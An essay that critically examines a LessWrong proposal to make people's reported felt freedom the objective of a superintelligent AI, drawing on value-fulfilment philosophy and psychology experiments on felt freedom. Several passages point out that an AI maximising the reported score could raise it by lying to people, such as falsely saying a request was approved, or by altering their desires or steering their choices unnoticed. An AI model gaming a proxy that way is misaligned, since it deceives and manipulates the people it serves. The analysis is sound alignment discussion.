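# Felt Freedom as a Signal of Value Fulfilment

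## The claim that feeling free shows whether a person's values are fulfilled

Felt freedom is a person's sense of being free, in a single decision or in life as a whole. Researchers have measured it for decades, mostly by asking people how free they feel. The World Values Survey has interviewees rate from 1 to 10 "how much freedom of choice and control you feel you have" over the way their lives turn out. *Correlational findings*, in the World Database of Happiness, lists a study that pooled the answers given by 267,870 adults in 74 countries between 1981 and 2004.

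In April 2023, Leo Glisic posted *Freedom Is All We Need* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. He conjectured that people feel free to the extent that they can live by their values. If so, an AI far more capable than any human could serve everyone's values by taking this feeling as its goal, without anyone first having to write those values down.

Whether feeling free could show whether a person's values are fulfilled depends on what makes the feeling change. Felt freedom is easily confused with three other things. A person's options are everything the person could in fact do or bring about, whether or not they know of it or want it. Actual control is how much a person's actions affect what happens. Value fulfilment is how far a person's life realises what they value, with more important values counting for more.

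Suppose a hospital nurse, Marta, uses an app each month to rank the evenings she wants off. She feels that her timetable is her own doing, so her felt freedom is high. But the app is faulty. It discards her rankings and assigns shifts at random. Her contract also lets her claim one fixed evening off a week, though she doesn't know this. Outside work, she cares most about her choir, which rehearses on Thursdays. In March she happens to get Thursdays off and sings every week. In April she has to work on Thursdays. She assumes that colleagues asked for those evenings first, and feels no less free than before.

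Between March and April, only her value fulfilment changed. If a colleague tells her in May about the fault, her felt freedom will drop although nothing else changes. Her felt freedom will stay the same if the hospital removes the clause from the contract without telling her, although she loses an option, or if a technician repairs the app without telling anyone, although she gains control.

An invented case can show that the four don't always go together, but not how often they fail to. The conjecture is about what generally goes together, so a few cases like Marta's wouldn't refute it.

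### Well-being as the fulfilment of values

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius holds that well-being, meaning what is good for a person, consists entirely in value fulfilment. *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (Tiberius, 2014) starts from a trade-off between two kinds of theory. Some theories define a good life by the person's actual psychology, such as pleasure, satisfaction, or getting what one wants. They have trouble explaining why such a life is worth aiming at, since a person with anorexia may want thinness above all else. Others define a good life by objective goods or human nature, and can prescribe a life that the person has no interest in living. Tiberius takes a middle path by basing well-being on what people value.

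For Tiberius, valuing something is a coordinated pattern of emotion and motivation toward something a person takes to matter for how their life is going. Someone who values being a parent makes plans around the child, enjoys their time together, feels disappointed at missing a ballet recital, and considers their success or failure as a parent when judging how their life is going. Values are steadier than preferences and come with standards of success, most of which do not depend on what the person believes. So, as she writes, "you may fail to fulfill your values, though you believe otherwise."

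If a person can be wrong about whether their values are being fulfilled, then a feeling can only be evidence of value fulfilment, not the same thing as it.

For Tiberius, the values that make up well-being have to be "appropriate", which Fabian (2023), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, explains as "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person". It must also be possible to fulfil them together over time. The review of her 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a man happily devoted to counting blades of grass and a slave content with slavery. Most people suspect that neither life is going as well as it seems from the inside. Tiberius allows that these lives could go well under certain conditions. Her theory leaves room to criticise a person's values, but only from within that person's own system of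 values, for example because a passion crowds out other things the person cares about, or because the person neglects the health that everything else requires.

A recent version of the theory ties well-being a little more closely to freedom. In a 2026 handbook chapter, Jason Raibley and Tiberius describe well-being as having values and realising them through one's own agency, according to the University of Kansas in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*. Marta's Thursdays in March came to her by luck, so on this version it is less clear that they count fully towards her well-being. Raibley warned that if the theory is right, none of the existing survey measures of well-being "is the whole story".

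### The Freedom-Integrates-Values Conjecture

Glisic claims no professional standing in AI safety and accepts that the idea may prove fatally flawed. In the post, Glisic looks for an objective function, the quantity an AI system acts to maximise, for an artificial superintelligence. An obvious candidate is the fulfilment of human values, but Glisic sees two obstacles to specifying it directly. First, people hold different values, weigh them differently, define them differently and disagree about what exercising them would involve. Second, asking people about their values doesn't solve the problem, because self-knowledge is incomplete, few people, if any, could list all their values, biases affect their answers, and values are complex, inconsistent and dependent on context.

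So Glisic looks for something in the person that already sums up how well their values are fulfilled, and proposes the emotion of freedom, as distinct from freedom as one value among others. The post defines freedom as "the extent to which a person is able to exercise their values". The Freedom-Integrates-Values Conjecture is that people feel free when they can exercise their values, and are likely to feel freer the more they can do so.

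The argument relies mainly on two examples. Glisic cannot levitate, but does not feel less free for it, because levitation is physically impossible. Glisic is also not allowed to rob a neighbour, but does not feel restricted by this, because Glisic does not want to. People feel restricted when they want to do something possible but something prevents them. They can also feel restricted when someone does something to them that they did not want. What people want depends on what they value, so the feeling should provide information about their values, including those they have never put into words.

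Glisic then makes a stronger claim, that the feeling is the "mathematical integral" of a person's values, weighted by their relative importance. He qualifies this by calling the feeling the best available approximation rather than a perfect sum. If people report it periodically, he argues, errors can disappear as they discover and revise what they value.

The examples make it plausible only that a blocked wish produces a sense of restriction. Each deals with a single action, and none involves weighing a career against a friendship or adding the two together. People might notice single obstacles very well without sensing how far their values are fulfilled overall.

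The word "best" also implies a comparison with other measures, and Glisic doesn't make one. The same post suggests having people list their values and divide 100 points among them. One could then ask how well each value is being fulfilled and compute the total. Whether felt freedom is a better measure than this questionnaire depends on whether the feeling reflects values missing from the list. If it doesn't, the questionnaire is probably at least as good, and it also shows which values are unfulfilled.

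Tiberius shares the worry about lists. Anyone trying to help a friend may be wrong about what the friend values, what a better life would look like, and what changes the friend could manage. But she proposes a different remedy, which is to start from what nearly everyone values, such as health, friendship, family ties and security, learn more about the particular person, and proceed with caution. She thinks this helps more than people expect.

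### The conjecture as a sum

Glisic gives no formula, but the description translates into one easily. Number a person's values from 1 to *n*. Let $w_i$ be the importance of value $i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $v_i$ be its fulfilment, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Felt freedom $F$ is then roughly

$$F \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Suppose someone values family, work and music, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Family life is going rather badly (0.4), work fairly well (0.6), and music is in between (0.5). Then

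$$F \approx 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.48$$

If we stretch this evenly over a scale from 1 to 10, it comes to about 5.3, so the person would probably answer 5.

Different lives can give the same total. Fulfilment levels of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5, which describe a person with a good family life whose work is going very badly, also give 0.48. The total can also rise while nothing in the person's life improves. If the original fulfilment levels stay the same but the person comes to care less about family and more about work, so that the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the total rises to 0.54.

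Values also may not add up like this. Tiberius describes Bob, who values work and family and never has enough time for both. If each value brought a constant gain per hour, the sum would be highest when Bob put every hour into the value with the larger gain. Tiberius denies that this would be best for him, since working all the time brings diminishing returns and damages his health and enjoyment, which he also values. The formula can accommodate Bob if each $v_i$ depends on the others, but then the feeling has to track something much more complicated than a weighted list. Some values are also part of, or a means to, others. A person may value marathons for the sake of health, or the piano as a way of valuing music, and a list with separate weights for each would count some things twice.

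Tiberius also thinks the "units" of value fulfilment are large. Several quite different lives may be about equally good for the same person, with no fact about which is slightly better. In that case, the difference between 0.48 and 0.50 may mean nothing, even if someone could measure it.

### From values to a number

The AI would observe only a number, not value fulfilment itself. Three links have to hold for that number to be any evidence about a person's values.

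Glisic's definition concerns being *able to exercise* one's values, while fulfilment requires success by their standards. Tiberius gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. Nobody stops her, so she can exercise her values all day and still fulfil very little of them. Values can also be fulfilled when a person is unable to act on them. A father who values his daughter's health gets what he values when she recovers, even if he could do nothing to help.

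Next, the ability has to affect how free the person feels. It can only do so through what the person notices and believes, which is why Marta felt no freer because of the contract she hadn't read but much freer because of the broken app.

People's answers must also reflect how free they feel. For this, they must take the question to be about freedom, think about more than the past week, and use the scale the same way from year to year. Glisic's proposal adds up scores across people, so a 6 must also mean roughly the same thing for different people.

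The connection between value fulfilment and the reported number weakens with each of the three links. Suppose, for illustration, that each link is a correlation of 0.7, which is strong by the standards of psychology, and that each step depends only on the one before it. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between value fulfilment and the reported number is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The reports would then account for roughly 12% of the variation in value fulfilment. That might be acceptable for a survey question, but it is low for the main measure a superintelligence is trying to increase.

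### The proposed objective

Glisic would give every person a "freedom score" between 0 and 1 and have the AI maximise the total. From time to time, each person might answer "How free do you feel?" on a scale of 1 to 10. The AI would learn what each person values and how much, partly from the 100-point lists. It would work to fulfil those values as the expected means to its goal, which is to make the person feel freer.

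Children would count, but older people's scores would weigh more, up to a certain age. The total would need adjusting for population size, since otherwise having more people would be an easy way to raise it. Glisic considers using the average instead, but points out that letting someone with a low score die of a curable disease would raise the average.

Several restrictions surround the objective:

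- The AI must protect the vote from coercion and bribery. One possible rule gives a score of zero to anyone who did not vote, or who voted under pressure.
- Ends never justify means. The AI may not harm people or separate loved ones without consent, however much the total would rise, and somebody would have to draw up a full list of forbidden acts.
- The AI should avoid lowering anyone's score. Where it can't, the gain to others must be some multiple of the loss.

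Glisic adds a duty to answer questions truthfully, and wants fooling people to take more effort than actually helping them.

It helps to compare this with a proposal that aims at actual control. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, another post that hopes to spare AI a detailed model of human values, would have AI maximise people's power over the future. The post draws on a measure called empowerment, which researchers have applied to simple artificial agents. In one version it is

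$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

where $A$ is what the agent does over some period, $S$ is the state of the world afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them: how much the actions reveal about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Between Marta's rankings and her timetable this quantity is zero, however free she feels. An older version used the agent's later sensations in place of the state of the world, and the post mentions a flaw in it. An agent standing in front of a mirror scores highly, because everything it does comes straight back to its senses, though it has gained no power over anything else.

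### Objections from the comments

The most substantial comment under *Freedom Is All We Need* argued that one person's freedom to bring about some future can be incompatible with another's freedom to prevent it. It added that resources are scarce, safety requires limits, and punishing a murderer does not undo the murder. Glisic agreed that there would be many conflicts but answered that the AI would have a reason to look for arrangements that suit both sides. Each person might have 70% of their values fulfilled at first, then 75% and later 80% as the AI finds new solutions.

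Maximising a sum doesn't particularly favour sharing like that. An arrangement that gives two neighbours scores of 1.0 and 0.5 has a higher total than one that gives them 0.7 each (1.5 against 1.4). The restriction on lowering scores would protect the second neighbour only if they already had more than 0.5. Glisic's reply also uses percentages of values fulfilled, while the AI's objective consists of feelings, and the two match only if the conjecture is true.

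The commenter next raised the case of a person whose wishes contradict each other over time. On Monday he badly wants something, and on Tuesday he just as badly wants to be rid of its consequence. The commenter asked whether the AI should keep spending resources on him or give them to a neighbour whose freedom takes fewer resources to provide. Glisic replied that the AI would direct its efforts to where they achieve the most, so a person with volatile values would get less, and *should* get less, until becoming more consistent. This is a drawback for a proposal that Glisic recommends partly because it lets values change, since people still working out what matters to them would get less help.

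The commenter also suspected that people asked how free they feel might "report on how satisfied they are, or something". Glisic called this a great point and added that words change meaning over time, as "liberal" has. There is some reason to take the worry seriously. In the pooled World Values Survey answers, people who reported more freedom and control also reported more happiness, with a regression coefficient of +0.36 according to the World Database of Happiness. This could be because freedom makes people happier, or because contented people give high ratings to whatever the interviewer asks about.

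### Three ways to remove a felt restriction

On Glisic's account, a person feels restricted only when they want something, think it possible, and find something in the way. The feeling therefore disappears if any one of these conditions is missing, a consequence that the comments did not take up. Glisic writes "physically possible", but the feeling can depend only on what the person believes is possible. Someone who wrongly believes that a cure exists and that officials are withholding it will feel the restriction keenly.

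Suppose that Marta, a nurse, asks her manager for Thursdays off so that she can sing in her choir. The manager refuses, and she feels restricted. Several changes could end that feeling. The manager could relent, and then Marta could sing again. Marta could stop caring about the choir, perhaps because someone talks her out of it or because she gives up. Or her beliefs could change. The manager might falsely tell her that no hospital in the country could spare a nurse on Thursdays, so that she thinks free Thursdays are as impossible as levitation. Falsely telling her that her request has been approved and will take effect soon would work equally well.

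The sense of restriction fades in all three cases, but she gets her Thursdays back only when the block goes. The same applies when other people do unwanted things to a person. They can stop, the person can stop minding, or they can carry on where the person won't find out.

Changing a desire or a belief can sometimes serve a person's values. Jane might do better by her own values if she gave up novels for an art she has a gift for, and a person who learns that a hope is impossible can put the effort elsewhere. But the feeling of restriction fades whether or not the change serves the person's values. Removing the obstacle does serve them, if Glisic is right that what people want follows from what they value. That premise has exceptions too. Raibley, in the University of Kansas article, uses a trip to the casino as an example of spending that does little for well-being. A gambler kept out by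 the doorman feels restricted, and letting him in would raise his score.

Glisic's conjecture also has difficulty with a person who, through depression, finds no value in anything. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece raises this case against Tiberius. Intuitively such a life goes badly, but it is hard to say so in terms of the person's values when there are none. On Glisic's account, someone who wants nothing has no blocked wishes and so nothing to feel restricted about, and the weighted sum has no values to add up.

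## What makes a decision feel free

Glisic argued from a few examples that people feel restricted when something blocks a wish. Psychologists have studied the feeling more directly by giving people a decision, changing something about it, and asking how free it feels. If felt freedom shows how well people's values are fulfilled, it should rise and fall with things that matter to those values.

### The process model and the outcome model

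Lau, Hiemisch and Baumeister (2015), in *The experience of freedom in decisions*, used six experiments to compare two explanations of why a decision feels free. Under the process model, which draws mainly on philosophical ideas about free will, the feeling comes from how a person chooses. A decision should feel freer with more options, conflicting reasons, uncertainty about what to do, and more effort in choosing. Under the outcome model, a decision feels free when the person expects it to turn out well, or when it already has.

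In *Functional Freedom*, Lau and Hiemisch (2017) compare two decisions. The first is between a tasty apple and a rotten one. Almost everyone takes the tasty one, so the options settle the matter. In the second, a conference invites you to give the main talk on the only weekend when a long-missed friend can go sailing. The options don't settle this decision, so you have to settle it yourself. Lau and Hiemisch therefore count the second decision as freer, other things being equal. If feelings followed this theory, the second decision would also *feel* freer, despite the effort and doubt it involves.

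A useful test is to compare a choice between two equally good options with a choice between two equally bad ones. Both choices have two options and no clear winner, so the process model gives no obvious reason for one to feel freer than the other. The outcome model predicts that the choice between good options will feel freer, and Lau and colleagues found that it did.

The other results also favoured the outcome model. *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action* (Baumeister, Lau and colleagues, 2018) lists what the six experiments varied: the number and diversity of options, uncertainty about the outcome, competing reasons, time pressure, whether there was a clear best option, and how hard it was to decide. The features that theorists link to free choice mostly made no difference to felt freedom, and some lowered it. The chance to put off the decision didn't generally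 raise it either. People felt freest when they got a good result with little effort.

The "little effort" part doesn't fit the name "outcome model" very well, because how easily someone decides is a feature of the process rather than the outcome. The experiments show that the process still matters, but less than the philosophical theories would suggest, and sometimes in the opposite direction. Ease might make people feel free because they take it as a sign that things will go well, or because it is pleasant.

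Other research also connects freedom with ease. *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will* reports that participants without philosophical training attributed more freedom and control to easy decisions, which had one clearly superior option, than to hard ones. They did so even though they thought people facing an easy decision were less able to decide otherwise.

### Hard choices feel less free but more self-determined

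Lau's group later asked whether people notice the openness of a hard decision. Research Outreach's *Do we feel free when we make hard decisions?* (2021), a feature that the researchers approved, describes the study. Participants chose which of three children's homes should get a donation, and the researchers varied how much the information about the homes conflicted. People felt freest when none of the information conflicted. When much of it conflicted, they felt less free but judged the decision to be less predetermined and more self-determined, meaning that they had to work it out for themselves. The group found the same pattern in a sample from the United States and Germany.

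So answers to "How free do you feel?" and "How much is this up to you?" can move in opposite directions. Baumeister and colleagues think free choice should be slow, effortful and difficult, because its purpose is to deal with situations that simple, automatic processes can't handle. They suspect that ordinary people misunderstand it.

But the donors seem to have understood their situation quite well. They recognised that the hard choice was more up to them, but they didn't feel free while making it, and it isn't clear that this was a mistake. According to Research Outreach, when Lau's group asked people to describe feeling free, their answers involved good outcomes, satisfied needs, reaching goals and less uncertainty. People may use "free" to mean something other than what the philosophers had in mind.

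Another possibility is that hard decisions feel unfree only to people who doubt they can handle them. Lau planned to test this in a research project for 2016 to 2018, along with whether tolerance for uncertainty makes a difference. *Finding causes for the dissociation of subjective and theoretical freedom in decisions*, a summary of the project by the German research funder DFG, says that psychologists would have to consider revising their theories of free decisions if none of the planned approaches closed the gap. The revised theories would probably give more weight to incentives and the satisfaction of needs.

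People's memories suggest a somewhat different answer. Stillman, Baumeister and Mele (2011) collected accounts of free and unfree actions from people's own lives. The free actions tended to involve deliberation, reaching goals and behaving morally. *Belief in Free Will*, from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, also mentions an emphasis on personal responsibility. Feldman identifies choice and the absence of constraint as the most important factors in such accounts.

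Reaching goals fits the outcome model, but deliberation fits the process model. One explanation is that people who have to tell a story about freedom choose memorable actions and leave out trivial ones, such as picking the better apple. The accounts may also reflect the donors' judgements of self-determination more than their feelings at the time. Under Glisic's proposal, people would answer "How free do you feel?" every few months and rely partly on memory, so their answers may reflect deliberation and responsibility more than ratings of a single fresh decision do.

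### Losing an option

In *The effects of constrained autonomy and incentives on the experience of freedom*, Lau and Wenzel (2015) took an option away from people making a real decision about whether to continue with a psychological experiment. Research Outreach describes what seems to be the same study in more detail. People had signed up for one study and could now choose a much longer version that paid more. For some of them, the original study was no longer available, so they could only do the long version or leave. The tasks ahead were either attractive or unattractive.

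Lau and Wenzel found that losing the option lowered felt freedom even when the task was attractive. An attractive task raised felt freedom, but the two effects were independent.

They also looked at how good people felt. Once the analysis included positive feelings, the attractive task had no further effect on felt freedom, but the missing option still had one. This suggests that a pleasant prospect makes people feel free by putting them in a good mood, while a constraint also affects felt freedom in some other way. However, this kind of analysis can't prove which came first, since feeling free might also improve someone's mood.

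The result suggests that people asked about freedom do, to some extent, report their satisfaction instead, as a commenter told Glisic they might. But the constraint had an effect that mood didn't explain, so felt freedom isn't the same as feeling good.

### Who decides what, when and how

The clearest evidence that constraints matter comes from *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency* (Vernhout, Marien and colleagues, 2026), which divides a decision into what to do, when to do it and how to do it. For example, an employer might let you choose your holiday but fix the dates, or a government might let you travel to work whenever you like, but only by public transport.

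In their first experiment, Vernhout and colleagues recruited 150 people online and had them imagine five everyday situations, such as planning a holiday, improving their health or organising a social event. Each situation involved three decisions, each made by either the participant or an institution. Participants saw all eight possible combinations for every situation, with a picture showing who decided what. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their freedom of choice, their control over the decision, how restricted their autonomy was, and how responsible they would feel if they failed. The researchers combined the four answers into a score for "experienced agency".

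| Decision made by the participant instead of an institution | Increase in the score, experiment 1 | Increase in the score, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to do | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| How to do it | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| When to do it | 1.37 | 1.20 |

In the first experiment, the three effects add up to a drop of about 4.9 points for someone who loses all three decisions, on a scale that spans 6 points. They accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the scores. The effects didn't rank in the same order for everyone, and for some people the timing mattered most.

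The second experiment, with 95 participants at Utrecht University, tested whether the promise of freedom later could make up for restrictions now. Only one of two groups read that they would be completely free to enjoy the situation as they wished once they reached the goal. The average difference between the groups was almost exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.17. Losing the choice of what to do was, if anything, slightly worse for people who had received the promise (2.12 points against 1.95).

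The researchers had expected the promise to help. They didn't check whether participants had taken it in, so participants may not have noticed it. They also suggest that people may process restrictions and the promise differently, because restrictions affect how a person selects an action, while the promise concerns what happens after the goal is reached.

This null result is weaker evidence against the outcome model than it may seem, because both groups read about reaching the same goal. The promise only emphasised that they could then enjoy it freely. A better test would have given one group a wonderful holiday and the other a dull one.

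### Number of options and intentional binding

All these studies rely on people's own ratings. Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, instead used an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's actions and their effects. When a voluntary action has an effect, people tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they are. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many take it as a sign of the sense of agency, though they still debate how closely the two are connected.

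Participants watched a clock whose hand went round once every 2.5 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 200 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In separate rounds, they judged a key press without a tone, or a tone without a key press. Comparing their judgements with and without the other event shows how far the press seems to move towards the tone, and the tone towards the press. In some rounds participants had to press one particular key, while in others they could choose from three or seven.

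With seven keys, people judged a press to be 58 milliseconds too early on average when no tone followed, but only 11 milliseconds too early when one did, a shift of 47 milliseconds towards the tone. They judged a tone to be 117 milliseconds too early on its own and 138 milliseconds too early after a press, a shift of about 20 milliseconds towards the press. The two shifts add up to 67 milliseconds of binding, compared with about 30 for three keys and 12 for one.

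The evidence for this apparent steady increase with the number of options is weak. Barlas and Obhi analysed data from 23 people, and only the difference between seven keys and one was statistically significant. They used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. With a two-tailed test, the result would have narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The averages raise another doubt. When a tone followed, people judged the key press to be 11 to 13 milliseconds too early, nearly the same regardless of the number of keys. Their judgements of presses without a tone varied more. A good part of the extra binding with seven keys therefore comes from the rounds without a tone, where the action had no effect to bind to.

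All seven keys produced the same tone, so having more keys to choose from gave people no more control over what happened. Nor did anyone have a reason to prefer one key over another. If the result holds up and binding does reflect the sense of agency, extra options can increase that sense even when they make no difference to the outcome.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lau and colleagues found that the result matters most, while Vernhout and colleagues found a huge effect of who decides. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments varied different things. Participants in Lau and colleagues' six experiments made the decisions themselves, so who decides couldn't have explained much. Vernhout and colleagues didn't vary how well things would turn out. Their "two-thirds of the variance" is a share of the variation their own design produced, and it would probably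 have been smaller if half of the imagined holidays had been terrible.

The outcome model may explain part of Vernhout and colleagues' result. When an institution chooses your holiday, you will probably expect a worse holiday than if you had chosen it yourself. This expected loss should be greatest when the institution chooses what you do, which is where they found the largest effect. A study could separate the two explanations by telling people that the institution happened to choose exactly what they would have chosen. If their ratings recovered, the cause would be the expectation of a worse holiday. If the ratings stayed low, people would seem to mind losing the decision itself.

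The difference in the evidence doesn't match whether the decision was real or imagined. Lau and Wenzel's participants made a real decision, and losing an option still lowered their felt freedom. The donation to the children's homes was an imagined scenario, and the easy choice felt freest there.

The way Vernhout and colleagues presented their scenarios probably made their effects larger. Each participant saw the same situation eight times, with a picture showing the one thing that changed. Someone who rates a holiday after seeing that the employer now picks the dates can easily guess what the researchers are studying. Vernhout and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have drawn attention to who was in control and away from the goal. But the presentation can't be the whole explanation, because Lau and Wenzel also found an effect of constraint when they compared a restricted choice with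 an unrestricted one in a single real decision.

A more convincing explanation is that losing an option affects felt freedom more than gaining one. In the six experiments, more options generally didn't make people feel freer. By contrast, Lau and Wenzel removed the study that people had come to do, and Vernhout and colleagues gave an institution decisions that people normally make for themselves. People who notice that someone is taking a freedom away often react with unpleasant arousal and resistance, which psychologists call reactance. People don't react this way to lacking an option they never had or expected. Adding a seventh kind of jam may therefore do little for felt freedom, even if removing someone's favourite could reduce it a lot.

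Barlas and Obhi's results don't settle this. If having a choice at all were what mattered, binding should have increased most between one key and three, but that difference wasn't significant.

The questions also differ between studies. Vernhout and colleagues combined freedom with control, restriction and responsibility. Two of their four questions come close to asking who makes the decision, which the picture had just shown. In *Choice freedom*, Botti, Iyengar and McGill distinguish being able to choose from the feelings of autonomy and personal control that it allows. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, an experiment on free will and hidden influence, answers to questions about control, restriction and deliberation agreed poorly. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.34, and it rose to 0.60 without the question about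 deliberation.

It was 0.93 for the four questions of Vernhout and colleagues. The answers about freedom therefore moved with the rest, so the mixed scale can't have created the effect on its own. But the answers may have agreed so well because the experiment changed only who decided, which affects all four. With a difficult donation, people could feel less free and more responsible at the same time, and a combined score would hide both changes.

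Together, the studies suggest that a decision feels free when a person expects a good result, finds the choice easy, and doesn't notice anyone taking the choice away from them. Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues list similar influences on the sense of agency, including the ease of selecting an action, the number of options and coercion.

### What the two models mean for the conjecture

If the process model were right, the Freedom-Integrates-Values Conjecture would be very hard to defend, because felt freedom would be evidence of how people choose, not of how their lives go. Someone who agonised over many difficult decisions would feel very free even if they all turned out badly. An AI that maximised felt freedom would have a reason to give people dilemmas.

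The outcome model supports Glisic's view much better. If people feel freer when things go well for them, and things go well when their values are fulfilled, then the feeling should carry some information about their values. But a good outcome in these experiments isn't the same as a fulfilled value. An attractive task is pleasant, but pleasant things are often not the most valuable. A student who cares about finishing her thesis may have to choose a dull afternoon in the archive over an enjoyable one elsewhere. If the incentive works through mood, as Lau and Wenzel's analysis suggests, the enjoyable afternoon would make her feel freer.

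People also rate a decision before they know how it will turn out. Someone who accepts a job in May because he expects to love it may feel very free that day. If he hates it by September, his rating in May was evidence of his hopes. Asking him again later would help only if he can tell by then how the decision has affected the things he values.

The donation study suggests that conflict between options can make a decision feel less free, even when the chosen option fulfils a person's values just as well. Suppose that Marta, the nurse from the earlier example, can spend a free Thursday either with her choir or with her father, who lives far away. Either would fulfil her values to the same high degree, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On another Thursday, her father is busy, and the alternative to the choir is ironing, which she would rate at 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 on both days, but she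 will probably feel freer on the day with the ironing.

This could also affect comparisons between people. Someone who cares about many things, and has good opportunities to pursue them, will often have to give up one for another, and will face more of these conflicts than someone with a single passion. If conflict lowers felt freedom in life as a whole, as it does in single decisions, the answers of the person with many interests will make their life look worse than it is.

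The finding about who decides fits Glisic's definition of freedom, since people who are allowed to choose for themselves are more able to exercise their values. But it makes felt freedom a poorer guide to whether a person's values are fulfilled when someone else fulfils them. The results of Vernhout and colleagues suggest that if an AI booked Marta the best holiday of her life without consulting her, she would rate her freedom in that decision as low. To get a high rating, the AI would have to leave the choice to her or influence it without her noticing.

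## Felt autonomy and living by one's values: the evidence from self-determination theory

The conjecture concerns whole lives rather than single decisions, which can feel free because they are easy or promise something pleasant. Its best support comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed over more than four decades. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (close ties to others). In *Goals, Congruence, and Positive Well-Being*, Sheldon and Kasser (2001) describe the need for autonomy as a need to feel free and uncoerced in what one does.

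In self-determination theory, autonomy is the experience of endorsing what one does rather than feeling pressured into it. It doesn't require acting alone or having many options. A woman who nurses her sick mother because she thinks it right can act autonomously even if nobody else is available to do it, while a man who chooses among forty careers to please his parents may not be acting autonomously.

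Self-determination theory suggests why felt freedom might signal value fulfilment. People feel autonomous when what they do matches their values. They also work harder at those things, so they succeed more often, and success fulfils the values. If each step holds, people who feel free should generally be fulfilling their values.

### From pressure to personal value

Sheldon and Kasser explain the theory's scale of motives with the example of a man changing his baby's nappy. If he does it only because his wife will scold him if he doesn't, his motivation is external. If he does it only because he would feel bad about himself otherwise, it is introjected, meaning he has taken in the demand without accepting it as his own. If he does it because he cares about the baby and believes in hygiene, it is identified. Sheldon and Kasser count him as self-determined in this last case, even though the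 task is no more pleasant.

*The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), a guide to measuring these motives, adds integrated motivation, where the person has also fitted the value together with the rest of who they are. A father who believes in looking after his child, but also thinks that a serious professional never leaves work early, holds the value but hasn't integrated it. Intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, is the theory's model of autonomous activity. People with no intention or motivation to do something are "amotivated".

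Glisic's examples leave out the case of the guilty father. Nobody is stopping him or doing anything to him, but he still feels pushed.

### The relative autonomy index

Researchers often combine the motives into a single number, the relative autonomy index. The *Exercise Self-Regulation Questionnaire (SRQ-E)* (2022) has a version for people who work out. It lists twelve reasons, such as "Because it is fun and interesting", and people rate from 1 to 7 how true each one is for them. Each kind of motive has three items, and the average of the three is the person's score for that motive. The index is then

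$$\text{RAI} = 2 \times \text{intrinsic} + \text{identified} - \text{introjected} - 2 \times \text{external}$$

Suppose Ines and Tom both go to the gym three evenings a week. Ines likes it and cares about her health. Tom worries about how he looks to others and feels ashamed when he skips a session.

| Kind of reason | Weight | Ines | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsic | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| Identified | +1 | 6 | 4 |
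| Introjected | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| External | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Index | | 10 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 12 | 4 + 4 − 6 − 10 = −8 |

The index can range from −18 to 18, so the two are far apart, although someone who saw them arrive at the gym would notice no difference.

The weights fit the conjecture poorly, because enjoyment counts twice as much as conviction. Someone who works out purely for fun (7 for intrinsic and 1 for everything else) scores 12, while someone who works out purely because it matters to them scores 6. The exercise questionnaire also has no items for integrated motivation, which concerns how an activity fits with everything else a person values and so comes closest to what Glisic has in mind.

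Subtracting also loses information. A person who answers 7 to every item and a person who answers 1 to every item both score 0, though the first has strong reasons of every kind, including guilt, and the second has hardly any reason to be at the gym.

### Goals that fit

Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot applied the scale to goals that people set for themselves. Sheldon recalls in *Optimizing free will* (2025) that he was surprised to find many people pursuing life goals they neither wanted nor liked.

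Sheldon and Elliot published the self-concordance model in 1999. A goal is self-concordant to the extent that it fits the person's interests and values. They measured this by asking 169 American students to list ten things they typically tried to do in daily life, and to rate from 1 to 9 how far they pursued each for external, introjected, identified and intrinsic reasons. *Study Sheldon & Elliot (1999)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives the wording. The score adds the identified and intrinsic ratings and subtracts the other two, so pursuing a goal out of conviction counts as much as pursuing it for fun.

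According to the model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, and this effort makes them more likely to succeed. Success then brings daily experiences that satisfy the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, and these experiences add up to greater well-being. Success should also satisfy these needs more when the goal was self-concordant.

Sheldon and Kasser describe the fullest of the early tests. At the start of a semester, students listed their goals, rated their reasons for pursuing them and reported their well-being. The researchers asked about effort and progress three times. On eight days, they also asked how autonomous, competent and connected the students had felt during their main activities. At the end of the semester, they measured well-being again. Every link in the model they tested was statistically significant.

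The strength of the relationship between self-concordance and well-being varied between samples. In a sample of 73 students listed by the World Database of Happiness, self-concordance at the start of the semester correlated at 0.29 with well-being at the time and at 0.39 with well-being three months later. After adjusting for starting well-being and success at the goals, the coefficient was 0.19. Among the 169 students, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.19, and after the same adjustment self-concordance had a significant benefit only for students who also attained their goals.

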